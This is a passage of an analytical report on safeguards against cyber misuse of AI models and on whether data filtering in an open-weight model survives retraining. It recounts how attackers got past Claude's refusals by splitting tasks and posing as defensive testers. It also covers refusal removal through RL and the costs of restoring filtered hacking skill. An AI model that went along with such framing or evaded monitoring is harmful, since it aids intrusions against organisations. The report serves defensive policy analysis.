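These programmes restore some of the defensive value that classifiers remove. They work best for established security companies and large organisations, which can easily prove who they are. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source program may find that harder, and may not have time to apply. Verification lowers the chance of misuse, but an approved user can still turn malicious or have their account stolen, so the developer still has to monitor what approved users do.

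Anthropic helps some defenders without giving them access to the model. The company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that direct access poses the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Someone who receives only a finished patch or a security alert has much less influence over it. Claude Security, a service for all of Anthropic's enterprise customers, works this way and used the capabilities of Mythos 5.1 in September.

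Even a patch shows where the flaw was, so a customer who submitted somebody else's code could learn something useful for an attack. But the customer would still have to write the exploit without the model's help. Moonshot can't limit K3.1 Pro's users to finished patches in this way.

### Account monitoring and bans

Developers monitor their records for suspicious patterns across many requests, which classifiers miss when they check one conversation at a time. They then investigate and close accounts. Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept all traffic to its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, for 30 days. It says it needs the data to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and that it doesn't train models on that data. This reduces privacy for business customers, who might otherwise have insisted that their data not be stored.

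Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the tool to attack about thirty organisations worldwide, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers broke into a few of them.

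The attackers had got past Claude's refusal training at the start by splitting the operation into small tasks that seemed innocent on their own and telling it that it worked for a security company doing defensive tests. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude did 80–90% of the work, including examining the victims' systems, writing exploit code, collecting passwords and sorting stolen data by its intelligence value. It also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords and presenting public information as secret.

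Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also developed better classifiers to flag such activity. Monitoring led to the bans and warnings only after some of the victims had lost data.

The case doesn't show how often monitoring succeeds, because an attack Anthropic never noticed would not appear in its report. A banned group can also open new accounts or switch to another company's model. Even so, the victims were better off than if the attackers had used a downloaded model, because then no developer would have seen the requests.

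### Withholding or withdrawing a model

A developer can also withhold a model from the public. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders and makers of critical software through its Glasswing programme. It wanted to test new safeguards on weaker models first, and began with Opus 4.7. About two months later, it considered the safeguards strong enough to release Fable 5.

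Withholding gave those with access time to find and repair flaws, and gave Anthropic time to improve its classifiers. Everyone else had to wait, including many defenders. The delay was also short. In September, Anthropic put Opus 5.5 on general sale, although it matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in its system card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) notes that the model comes with the safeguards developed for the company's most capable models. Six days later, Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5, from a cheaper line of models. Constantin's *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits* (2026) describes it as the first Sonnet model to have cyber limits.

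A developer can also withdraw a closed model after its release. On 12 June, the US government responded to the Amazon report with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. The shutdown cut off all Fable 5 users for almost three weeks over a bypass that Anthropic considers minor, but it would also have contained a serious one.

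Some developers have published thresholds for when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model's cyber capability as "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. A model qualifies if it can automate either complete operations against reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in this area.

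Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels", with alert thresholds below them. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks in 2025, but Google judged that it had not reached the critical level.

Unlike Moonshot's rule, these thresholds don't depend on what rivals have released. But OpenAI allows itself to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which could include a powerful open-weight model.

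### Making the model itself worse at hacking

Anthropic has also tried to limit hacking skill during training, which is the closest parallel to Moonshot's step among closed models. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that while training Opus 4.7 it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to reduce them more than other skills. Anthropic did not explain how in the announcement. It could have removed data, left out security tasks or trained the model against using certain skills.

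On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1%, against 73.8% for Opus 4.6 and 83.1% for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was clearly better than Opus 4.6 at programming, so one would have expected its cyber score to rise too. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, also judged that Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 had similar cyber abilities.

The flat score may mean that the measure worked, or it may reflect unrelated differences between the two models. To find out, Anthropic would have had to train a second Opus 4.7 without the measure, as Moonshot did for K3.1 Pro, and compare the two versions.

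Anthropic says it took a simpler approach with the next two Opus models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and intentionally avoided training them on cyber tasks. Opus 5 still became much better at these tasks, which Anthropic attributes to the model's greater general ability. Moonshot gave nearly the same explanation for the cyber skill that remained in K3.1 Pro. Both companies have an interest in saying that the skill was hard to avoid, but their agreement makes the explanation more credible.

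Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but was far behind at exploiting them. Leaving out cyber training may therefore limit a model's ability to develop exploits more than its ability to find flaws. A plausible reason is that finding a flaw is close to ordinary debugging, while turning it into a working attack takes more specialised practice. However, Mythos 5 belongs to a more capable and more expensive class of models, which could also explain the gap.

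Moonshot's own comparison suggests a smaller effect on exploits, but its test was small and gave the models hints. The two results are hard to reconcile without knowing how much security training each company left out.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure during training | experiments to reduce cyber skills | no deliberate training on cyber tasks | security material removed from mid-training data and RL tasks |
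| Main published comparison | Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | the same model without the measure |
| Result | about level with Opus 4.6 | close at finding flaws, far behind at exploiting them | 81.0% instead of 90.5% on exploit tasks |
| Other protection | classifiers and verified access | classifiers, fallback and verified access | refusals |

Moonshot disclosed more about what its measure achieved than Anthropic did in either announcement. The result mattered less to Anthropic, because it could still block requests if a model turned out too skilled. It had to rely on that protection with Opus 5.5, which had closed the gap to the Mythos line, so it temporarily widened the classifiers' safety margin. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak before release.

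### Western open-weight models

Western companies that publish weights have the same problem as Moonshot. OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. It had removed harmful chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content from the pretraining data with a filter reused from an earlier model, and trained both models to refuse harmful requests.

OpenAI assumed that some users would try to undo these safeguards, so it tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible before releasing it. For cyber risk, it trained a copy with RL on hacking exercises. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes the method. OpenAI went ahead with the release after concluding that even this copy stayed below the High threshold.

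Moonshot measured how much a change in training reduced the model's cyberattack skill, while OpenAI measured how much skill a determined user could add. OpenAI's test is more useful for deciding whether to publish weights, because it accounts for what people can do with them afterwards. But testing alone does not make a model safer. A developer could combine the two methods by removing the security material, trying to train the skill back in, and publishing the weights only if the model's skill stayed below a limit set in advance.

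In 2024, Meta took another approach with Llama 3.1 405B by testing whether it helped people hack. Sixty-two volunteers from Meta's staff, half of them with experience in offensive security, attempted hacking exercises first without the model and then with it. Meta found no significant benefit from the model. Such a study measures marginal risk quite directly by comparing how people perform with the model and with only other resources. But the result is weak evidence about current models, because the volunteers used Llama as an assistant, whereas a model such as K3.1 Pro can carry out much of an attack itself.

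### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Where it acts | Can the developer update it after release? | Does it survive download? | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's data removal | training data and tasks | only by releasing a new model | yes, but further training may restore the skill | exploit score of 81.0% instead of 90.5% |
| Refusal training | the model's behaviour | only by releasing a new model | yes, but users can bypass it | K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but up to 99.4% after a bypass |
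| Classifiers | requests and answers | yes | no, because users can leave them out | over 99% of attempts with one known bypass blocked, but more false alarms |
| Fallback to a weaker model | flagged requests | yes | no | no switch in over 95% of Fable 5 sessions |
| Verified access | the user's identity and purpose | yes | no | admission rules, but no measured effect on misuse |
| Monitoring and bans | patterns across requests and accounts | yes | no | espionage campaign stopped after some break-ins |
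| Withholding | access to the model | yes, while the weights stay private | no | Mythos Preview limited to selected partners |

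## Who can run the public weights, and which controls no longer apply

Most safeguards for closed models work only while the developer runs the model. Since 4 November, anyone with enough hardware has been able to run a private copy of K3.1 Pro. People without the hardware can buy access from a hosting company that runs the model on its own machines.

### What changes when someone else runs the model

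Users of Moonshot AI's own service have to accept the *Kimi Terms of Services*. Every request passes through servers that Moonshot controls, so the company can screen it, record it and close the account that sent it. Moonshot can also change the service for everyone at once, for example by adding a filter against the bypass that FAR.AI found.

It is unclear how much Moonshot uses these powers. When the British and American institutes tested K3 in July, before its weights were public, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Unless the testers had special access, Moonshot either did not screen for requests for attacks or screened for them badly. By publishing the weights, Moonshot may therefore have lost mainly the chance to add better controls later.

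On 10 November, six days after the release, Microsoft (2026) announced that customers of its Foundry platform could use K3.1 Pro. Another company, Fireworks, runs the model, while Microsoft handles deployment and governance for business customers. These companies can screen requests, keep records and close accounts, but they decide how strictly to do so. Moonshot no longer sees the requests unless a contract gives it access.

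Databricks, another hosting company, has its own terms for Kimi models, which let it suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably suspects a violation. This is useful, but a suspended customer can switch to another host. *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on the comparison site ModelIndex.ai, listed 26 providers for K3 on 5 October. If even one of them failed to check its customers, attackers could use it.

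When someone runs a private copy of the model, no outside company sees the requests. TechInformed cites guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that organisations deploying AI agents should decide in advance who approves the system's access, monitors its behaviour, reviews incidents and can stop it. A responsible company can assign these jobs to its own staff, but an attacker can run the model without them.

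| Control | Moonshot's own service | Hosting company | Private copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request screening | Moonshot can do it | the host can do it | only if the operator adds it |
| Account checks | Moonshot can do them | the host can do them | none |
| Usage logs | Moonshot can keep them | the host can keep them | only the operator's own |
| Updates | Moonshot can replace the model | the host chooses the version | the operator can keep the old version |
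| Recall | Moonshot can switch the model off | the host can stop selling it | not possible |

### How much hardware the model needs

K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights. 问舟 reports that they take up 5.6 TB at two bytes each and 1.4 TB at half a byte each. Storing the weights less precisely saves memory but can make the model slightly worse.

The files for K3, which has the same number of weights, take up 1.56 TB, according to the newsletter Interconnected. They use a format with about half a byte per weight. The space beyond that probably holds scaling factors and parts of the model that Moonshot stored more precisely.

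K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion of its weights, or 3.7%, for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, divides much of the model into specialised parts and chooses a few of them for each token. It needs about a twenty-seventh of the computation that using every weight would take, but it saves little memory, because the next token may need different parts and the whole model therefore has to be quickly available.

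Large models run on accelerators, chips built for this kind of calculation. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB of memory, so six of them could hold 1.56 TB. Data centres usually install them in machines of eight, which have about 2.3 TB in total, leaving roughly 0.7 TB for the text the model is working on.

中华网's *GPUStack Day 0 支持 Kimi-K3* (2026), published three days after K3's weights came out, confirms that one machine with eight B300s can run the model. Ten simultaneous requests of 64,000 tokens each took 100.5 seconds with one common program for running models and 150.8 seconds with another. The testers used random text, so real work could run at a different speed. K3.1 Pro should fit on the same machine, and Moonshot changed some of its layers so that long texts take less computation.

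Two prices give a rough idea of the rental cost. The cloud company Nebius raised its price for a B300 to $9.50 an hour on 1 October, according to 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported an estimated market price of $10.85 on 28 November.

| Version of the weights | Size | B300s needed to hold it | B300s in full machines | Rent per hour | Rent per day |
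|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bytes per weight | 5.6 TB | 20 | 24 | $228–260 | about $5,500–6,200 |
| Same size as K3's files | 1.56 TB | 6 | 8 | $76–87 | about $1,800–2,100 |
| Half a byte per weight | 1.4 TB | 5 | 8 | $76–87 | about $1,800–2,100 |

Older chips also work. Nvidia's H200 has 141 GB of memory, so the 1.56 TB version would need 12 of them, which means using two eight-chip machines. At Nebius's price of $5.40 per chip per hour, the two machines would cost about $86 an hour.

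### Which attackers the cost keeps out

Someone with an ordinary computer could not practically run a private copy. A top gaming card has 32 GB of memory, so even the smallest version in the table would need 44 of them. The person could keep the weights on a disk and load them as needed, but the computer might have to read about 52 GB for each token. At 10 GB a second, each token would take about five seconds, and an agent that wrote 100,000 tokens would take about six days.

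Rent of about $2,000 a day would deter a casual attacker, but not a state intelligence service or a successful criminal group. A group could also rent the machine for a few hours at a time. The company that owns the machine would know who paid and could cut off the customer after a complaint, but it would not normally see what the model was doing. Criminals might also use a stolen account to hide who paid.

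Access through a hosting company costs much less. Microsoft charges $2.05 per million input tokens and $10.35 per million output tokens, almost the same as Moonshot's own $2 and $10. Recently processed input costs $0.20 per million tokens. Artificial Analysis spent an average of $2.11 per task when it ran K3.1 Pro on its general intelligence tests.

A long attack would cost more, but still not much. In the simulated attack on a company network, the institutes allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. An agent resends its earlier work at every step, so most of those tokens would be repeated input. With a hypothetical split of 95 million tokens of repeated input, 4 million of new input and 1 million of output, an attempt would cost $37 at Moonshot's prices. Even if the real split is different, the cost would have to be many times higher to exclude many people.

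By the same estimate, renting eight B300s for an hour would cost about as much as two attempts through a host. Writing a million tokens takes 3.6 hours at 77 tokens a second, the speed Artificial Analysis measured on Moonshot's service, so a private copy would have to run about eight attempts in parallel to save money. An attacker with a single target would normally pay extra for privacy, but a group with many targets might get both privacy and a lower price.

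People who can't afford the hardware can still get cheap access through a host, but the host could notice them. Those who can afford to run a private copy avoid that risk, and are also more likely to have the skills to finish an attack that the model gets only partly right. Hosts' controls are worth having, but they work best against the less dangerous attackers.

### What the licence asks of users and hosts

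Moonshot AI's download page for the model, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists a separate licence called "kimi-k3.1-pro". Its terms may differ from those of the K3 licence, but the K3 licence is a good guide to what Moonshot has required of users so far.

Moonshot AI's K3 licence doesn't mention hacking, malware or any other cyber misuse. It requires users to comply with "applicable laws and regulations", which would cover illegal break-ins, though what counts as illegal depends on each country's laws. It lets anyone copy, change, sell and fine-tune the model free of charge. Fine-tuning K3 to make it better at hacking would therefore not by itself break the licence, as long as it was legal.

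The more detailed conditions concern money and credit:

- A company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12 months.
- A product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently.

Neither condition applies to internal use, meaning use that gives nobody outside the organisation access to the model, its output or its abilities. The licence doesn't require hosts to screen requests, verify customers, keep logs or report attacks.

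Moonshot's licence terms have become stricter since K2, but not on misuse. Willison (2026) explains in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the K2 licence of July 2025 was the MIT licence, a short and permissive standard text, with only the credit requirement added. The K3 licence added the rule for hosting companies.

That rule could still help with security. Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. If K3.1 Pro has the same rule, Moonshot has to negotiate with nearly all the large hosts, and could require screening, customer checks and incident reports in each agreement. The terms of these agreements are not public. Very strict conditions might lead some hosts to offer a rival's model instead, and hosts below the threshold would not need an agreement.

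Moonshot could enforce the licence against a large host fairly easily, because the host advertises its service, has money to lose and usually wants to keep offering Moonshot's models. Moonshot could refuse a new agreement, end an existing one if the contract allows it, or sue an unlicensed host for copyright infringement.

Enforcing the license would not work well against an attacker with a private copy. Moonshot would first have to identify the attacker and show that the attack involved its model. Someone willing to risk prison for hacking is also unlikely to worry about a copyright claim. A clause against cyber misuse would give hosts a clearer reason to close accounts, but it wouldn't change much for private copies.

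### Old versions stay in use

Moonshot could delete K3.1 Pro from Hugging Face, but this would not affect existing copies. The K3 licence also lets people redistribute the files, and other websites may host them. The testers who ran K3 on eight B300s downloaded it from ModelScope.

Public weights let other companies keep offering a model after its developer withdraws it. Moonshot closed the Kimi K2 series to new users of its own service on 31 October and plans to retire it by the end of December, according to TrustList's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), an entry in a software directory. But on 27 November the hosting company Novita was still selling access to the first K2 model, according to *Kimi K2 0711 API Pricing & Speed*. If Novita stopped, another company could use the public weights to offer the model.

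Old versions of a public model stay available, which helps honest users who have built software around them but also lets attackers avoid a safer successor. If Moonshot improved its data filter for the next Kimi, attackers could keep using K3.1 Pro and would switch only if the new model was more useful to them. Moonshot also can't withdraw K3.1 Pro the way Anthropic temporarily withdrew Fable 5.

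### Why a limit on ability still works after download

Refusal training also remains in the public weights, but users can bypass it, as FAR.AI did. No prompt can make a model use a skill it doesn't have, so limiting the model's ability is the only safeguard that doesn't depend on the user's cooperation or a company's monitoring. Further training might restore the skill, however.

Once a user has bypassed the refusals on a private copy, the main protection left is whatever reduction in capability the data removal achieved. Even a small reduction is therefore more valuable for an open model than for a closed one.

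But the reduction was small. If every attempt at every task on Moonshot's exploit test had the same chance of success, the data removal would have raised the average number of attempts per working exploit by 28%, from 1.84 to 2.35. Moonshot charges 33% less per token for K3.1 Pro than for K3, according to PyTorchKR's *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. That price cut would more than offset the cost of the extra attempts.

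The reduction would be more useful if the released model could never solve the tasks it failed, because about one exploit in ten would then be out of reach for someone who relied entirely on the model, however much they spent. A skilled attacker could still finish some of those exploits by hand. Whether or not the model can eventually solve those tasks, removing the data makes attacks somewhat harder but doesn't keep any group of attackers out, and it can't replace the monitoring that a private copy lacks.

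### Use since 4 November

It is unclear whether attackers or defenders have used the public weights in real operations. The best-documented use of K3.1 Pro is the more than 17,500 Agent Arena sessions that 问舟 reported on 5 November, but Arena must have collected nearly all of them while the model was still available only through Moonshot. The sessions also cover work, programming and chat in general, and the published results don't show how many involved security.

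A lack of reported attacks would not be strong evidence that none had happened, because Moonshot has no records of what people do with private copies. Investigators might find the model on a seized machine, but the victim would usually see only the attack, which may look the same whichever model wrote the code.

Defensive use should be easier to document. Security teams often publish the flaws they have fixed, and they have little reason to hide which model helped find them. But they may wait weeks or months before publishing, to give users time to install the fix.

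## Whether further training can restore the removed skills

Anyone with the weights can train K3.1 Pro further, so the data removal protects only if the lost skill is hard to restore. It is not known how hard that is. Maier's detailed account of the launch post mentions no retraining test, and as of early December 2026 nobody else appears to have published one for this model. FAR.AI got past K3.1 Pro's refusals with text alone, so its result doesn't show how further training would affect the model's skill at writing exploits.

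Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives retraining. Researchers measure it by fine-tuning the protected model on the unwanted subject, as an attacker would, and recording how much training it takes before the skill returns. Several teams have done this with other models, mostly for biology and medicine.

### Hidden skills and missing skills

A model trained to refuse a request usually still has the skill to fulfil it, so undoing the refusal only requires changing when the model uses that skill. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. An extra round of RL rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model could keep its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

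If the developer left the training out, the model has no finished skill for further training to uncover. A model that knows Finnish but declines to speak it needs only a little training to start, while one that has never seen Finnish needs Finnish texts and enough computing power to learn from them.

The released Kimi K3.1 Pro still has most of its cyberattack skill. It solves 81.0% of the tasks on Moonshot's exploit test, and it probably keeps what K3 learned about security in pretraining. Moonshot left out some of the later training on security text and practice tasks, so any skill the model lacks is probably one it never learned.

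The estimated success rate of 43% per attempt is a good starting point for RL, because 16 attempts at a typical task would include about seven successes to reward.

Restoring the skill should therefore take less work than teaching it to a model that never had it, but more than removing a refusal, because someone still has to supply suitable tasks and pay for the training.

### Filtered knowledge in biology and medicine

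The main evidence that the effects of filtering can survive retraining comes from *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025). In it, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of them in a mid-training stage. For the filtered versions, they removed biology texts that could be relevant to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. These made up 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the mid-training documents.

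The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by post-training methods. Those methods generally do badly, and according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can restore the lost ability at negligible cost.

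O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles, which have nothing to do with weapons. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, but it did not bring back the filtered knowledge. A user who adapts a filtered model to ordinary work is therefore unlikely to restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

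Each run of the attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost less than $200 at Nebius's current price. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run 100 training steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect good training texts to be harder to get than computing power, and note that the project that produced their texts and test questions had cost more than $200,000.

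Even without retraining, their filtered models did well on a test of 1,000 questions if the prompt included a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but every defence failed once the researchers combined fine-tuning with a passage in the prompt. Moonshot AI says K3.1 Pro can take in a million tokens at once, so a user could give it a large amount of the security writing that the filter removed.

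#### Results from 2026

Later experiments by Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights and filtered single tokens, instead of whole documents, from the training data. They note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from snippets in otherwise English documents, so even small amounts of leftover text can matter.

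Token filtering left the largest model in the study so poor at medical text that an unfiltered model could have matched it with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Token filtering was also ten times as robust to hostile fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method, which trains a finished model to lose its knowledge of a subject. Filtering damaged medical ability more in larger models, which is encouraging, but K3.1 Pro has about 1,500 times as many weights as the largest model in the study.

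*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) reports much less durable results for filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi removed the fifth of the training text most related to medicine, then fine-tuned each model on medical articles until it predicted such articles as well as a model trained on unfiltered text. They also tested adding suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which makes it worse at predicting them.

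| Protection (model with 1.03 billion weights) | Fine-tuning tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million |

The attacker needed only about one token of fine-tuning for every 200,000 tokens of pretraining to undo document filtering. This was no harder in larger models. The smallest model, with 113 million weights, needed 0.13 million tokens. Suppression was more durable in larger models, but the attacker still overcame it with a tiny fraction of the original training.

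These numbers seem to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, whose models resisted training on about 3,000 times as many tokens as it took to undo document filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's study. The difference probably comes largely from the tests. *Deep Ignorance* used factual questions, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical articles. A model can get better at that by picking up the articles' vocabulary and style before it learns many facts. Estimates of how much further training a safeguard can withstand therefore depend heavily on the test, and the relevant test for K3.1 Pro is whether it can complete exploits.

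Glarou and Jaggi also found that the size of the initial drop can be a poor predictor of how long it lasts. In one comparison, two variants of suppression raised a model's prediction error on medical text by 0.47 and 10.99, but the attacker needed almost the same amount of fine-tuning to undo them, respectively 1.66 and 1.62 times as much as for filtering alone. Nearly all of the larger drop disappeared within the first few steps. Moonshot's 9.5 points likewise can't be used to judge how durable its measure is.

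### OpenAI's worst-case test for hacking

None of those experiments concerns hacking. OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss does, and it found that specialised training added little.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss-120b with RL on 264 exercises from hacking competitions and gave it a command line, security tools and web access. Then they tested it on harder, professional-level exercises and on five simulated networks.

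The score on the professional exercises rose by less than the margin of error. No version completed any of the simulated networks without hints. The researchers also tried having the model imitate a stronger model's successful solutions and having it choose among several possible next steps, but neither method gained more than four percentage points. No version did better than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company rated below its High threshold for cyber risk.

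The researchers attribute most failures to weak general skills. The model misjudged how long commands would take, used its tools badly and gave up on promising approaches too soon. It had already received extensive RL on general tasks, so training on a few hundred hacking exercises did little to fix these problems.

The same study achieved much larger gains in biology, mainly by removing refusals and improving the model's use of a web browser. Neither change helped with hacking, because gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests and rarely found anything useful online.

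This is reassuring for models like gpt-oss, but less so for K3.1 Pro, which is far better at long tasks with tools. The weaknesses that held gpt-oss back should therefore limit it less. OpenAI's data filter covered weapons of mass destruction, not hacking, so the study measured how much hacking skill further training could add to a model, not how quickly a model regains a skill that its developer had filtered out. OpenAI did not test training gpt-oss on the removed documents, which Wallace and colleagues list as a possible source of further gains.

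Moonshot's unfiltered checkpoint, which scored 90.5%, is more direct evidence. If the gap between it and the filtered version is real, security training adds skill even to a model this strong. It is still unclear whether adding the security material afterwards works as well as mixing it into the main training.

### Why the biology results may not carry over

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that a model can get only from a small share of its training documents. They don't expect it to work for general tendencies, such as a readiness to produce insults. Exploit writing fits neither description well, because it draws mostly on the programming and debugging skills that Moonshot kept.

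An attacker could use reinforcement learning to restore hacking skills without knowing the solutions, because hacking tasks provide their own feedback. Restoring biological knowledge requires expert texts, because a model can't work out the facts for itself.

Training material for cyberattacks is also easier to find, because many bug fixes and vulnerability reports are public, and removing them from the internet would harm defenders. Dangerous biological texts are probably rarer and more closely guarded.

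But to turn a public report into a training task, someone has to set up the vulnerable software, make sure the flaw can be exploited and write a reliable check for success. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI used training data that covered cryptography exercises well but included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and they name the data's small size and limited variety as a weakness. If OpenAI found such tasks hard to collect, most criminal groups would too.

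Exploit skill is probably easier to restore than filtered biological knowledge, especially in a model that has kept most of that skill. An attacker would mainly need good tasks and enough computing power, and computing power is a more serious obstacle with K3.1 Pro than with the small models in the experiments.

### What it would cost to retrain K3.1 Pro

K3.1 Pro uses about 15 times as many weights per token as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. If computing costs rose in proportion, the same 300 million tokens of fine-tuning would cost about $2,800 on rented H200s. The actual cost could be several times higher, because very large models are hard to train efficiently.

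Memory is the bigger problem. Training all the weights commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the computer also stores a correction for each one and a record of earlier corrections. Training 2.8 trillion weights would therefore take about 45 TB, which requires 20 machines with eight B300s each. Renting them would cost roughly $36,000–42,000 a day. Lighter methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a much smaller set of additional ones, so they need far fewer machines. O'Brien and colleagues used both approaches in their attacks.

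RL costs more than training on texts because the model has to generate all the attempts. If a run needed 10,000 attempts and each cost $37, the attempts alone would cost $370,000. The $37 figure is the estimate for one long attack on a simulated network at Moonshot's prices. Exploit tasks may take fewer tokens, but the total would probably still be too high for most individuals and affordable for a state or a rich criminal group.

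However, only one of them has to pay for the retraining, because whoever does it can publish or sell the result for everyone else to run. Wallace and colleagues point out that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public, so people do share modified models. That doesn't prove someone will do the same for hacking, because removing refusals is much cheaper than teaching a model to write better exploits.

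A security company might restore the skill by fine-tuning K3.1 Pro to test its customers' software. If the company published the improved model for other defenders, attackers could use it too.

Few attackers now have a reason to spend this much just to undo the data removal, because they can make a few more attempts with the released model or use DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which scores slightly higher. Anyone who pays for retraining will probably want a model better than the unfiltered checkpoint. The highest score K3.1 Pro can reach with further training therefore matters at least as much for estimating the danger as how soon it reaches 90.5%.

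### A test that would settle the question

The obvious test is to retrain the released version of K3.1 Pro and the unfiltered checkpoint on the same tasks with the same amount of computing power. Testers would measure both on a public benchmark before retraining and at several points during it.

Let R(b) be the released model's success rate after a retraining budget b, and U(b) the unfiltered model's. The test would then produce two useful numbers:

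- the smallest budget at which R(b) reaches U(0), which is the cost of undoing the data removal
- the gap U(b) − R(b) at each budget, which is the advantage that the original security training still gives

A test of whether further training restores the removed skills has to retrain the unfiltered model as well as the released one. Suppose the released model's score rose from 81% to 91%. That rise alone would not show that the data removal had stopped working, because the unfiltered model might have reached 99% with the same training. If both models reached 91%, retraining would have erased the difference between them.

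The testers should also retrain both versions on ordinary programming tasks. If that also closed the gap, normal use and adaptation of the model would be enough to undo Moonshot's measure. *Deep Ignorance* found no such effect for biology, but programming is much closer to hacking than Wikipedia articles are to biological weapons. It would also be useful to compare the two models when both are given relevant security documents in the prompt, without retraining.

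ExploitBench would be a reasonable public benchmark to use. The testers would have to keep its 41 vulnerabilities, and any published solutions to them, out of the retraining material. They should count complete exploits and run each task many times, since the difference between the versions may be small. A second set of tasks with software other than V8 would show whether the result applies more widely.

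Only Moonshot is known to have the unfiltered checkpoint, so the full test requires its cooperation. Moonshot could run the test itself, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI did not release the fine-tuned versions, and Moonshot would also have to keep its retrained models private and publish only the scores.

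Results from an outside tester would be more convincing. The UK's AI Security Institute is best qualified, since it has already tested K3 with its American counterpart, and several of its researchers worked on *Deep Ignorance*. Irregular also has experience with K3. Moonshot might hesitate to give its most capable hacking model to a foreign government or a security company, but it could let them run the test on Moonshot's servers.

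Outsiders can do about half of this without Moonshot's help. They can retrain the released model and measure how much it improves, which would give some idea of what a well-funded attacker could achieve. A university group could also train a much smaller coding model twice, with and without security material in mid-training and RL, and then retrain both. The result would not apply directly to a model of K3.1 Pro's size, but it would test the kind of filtering that Moonshot used. The experiments on biology and medicine all filtered the pretraining data instead.
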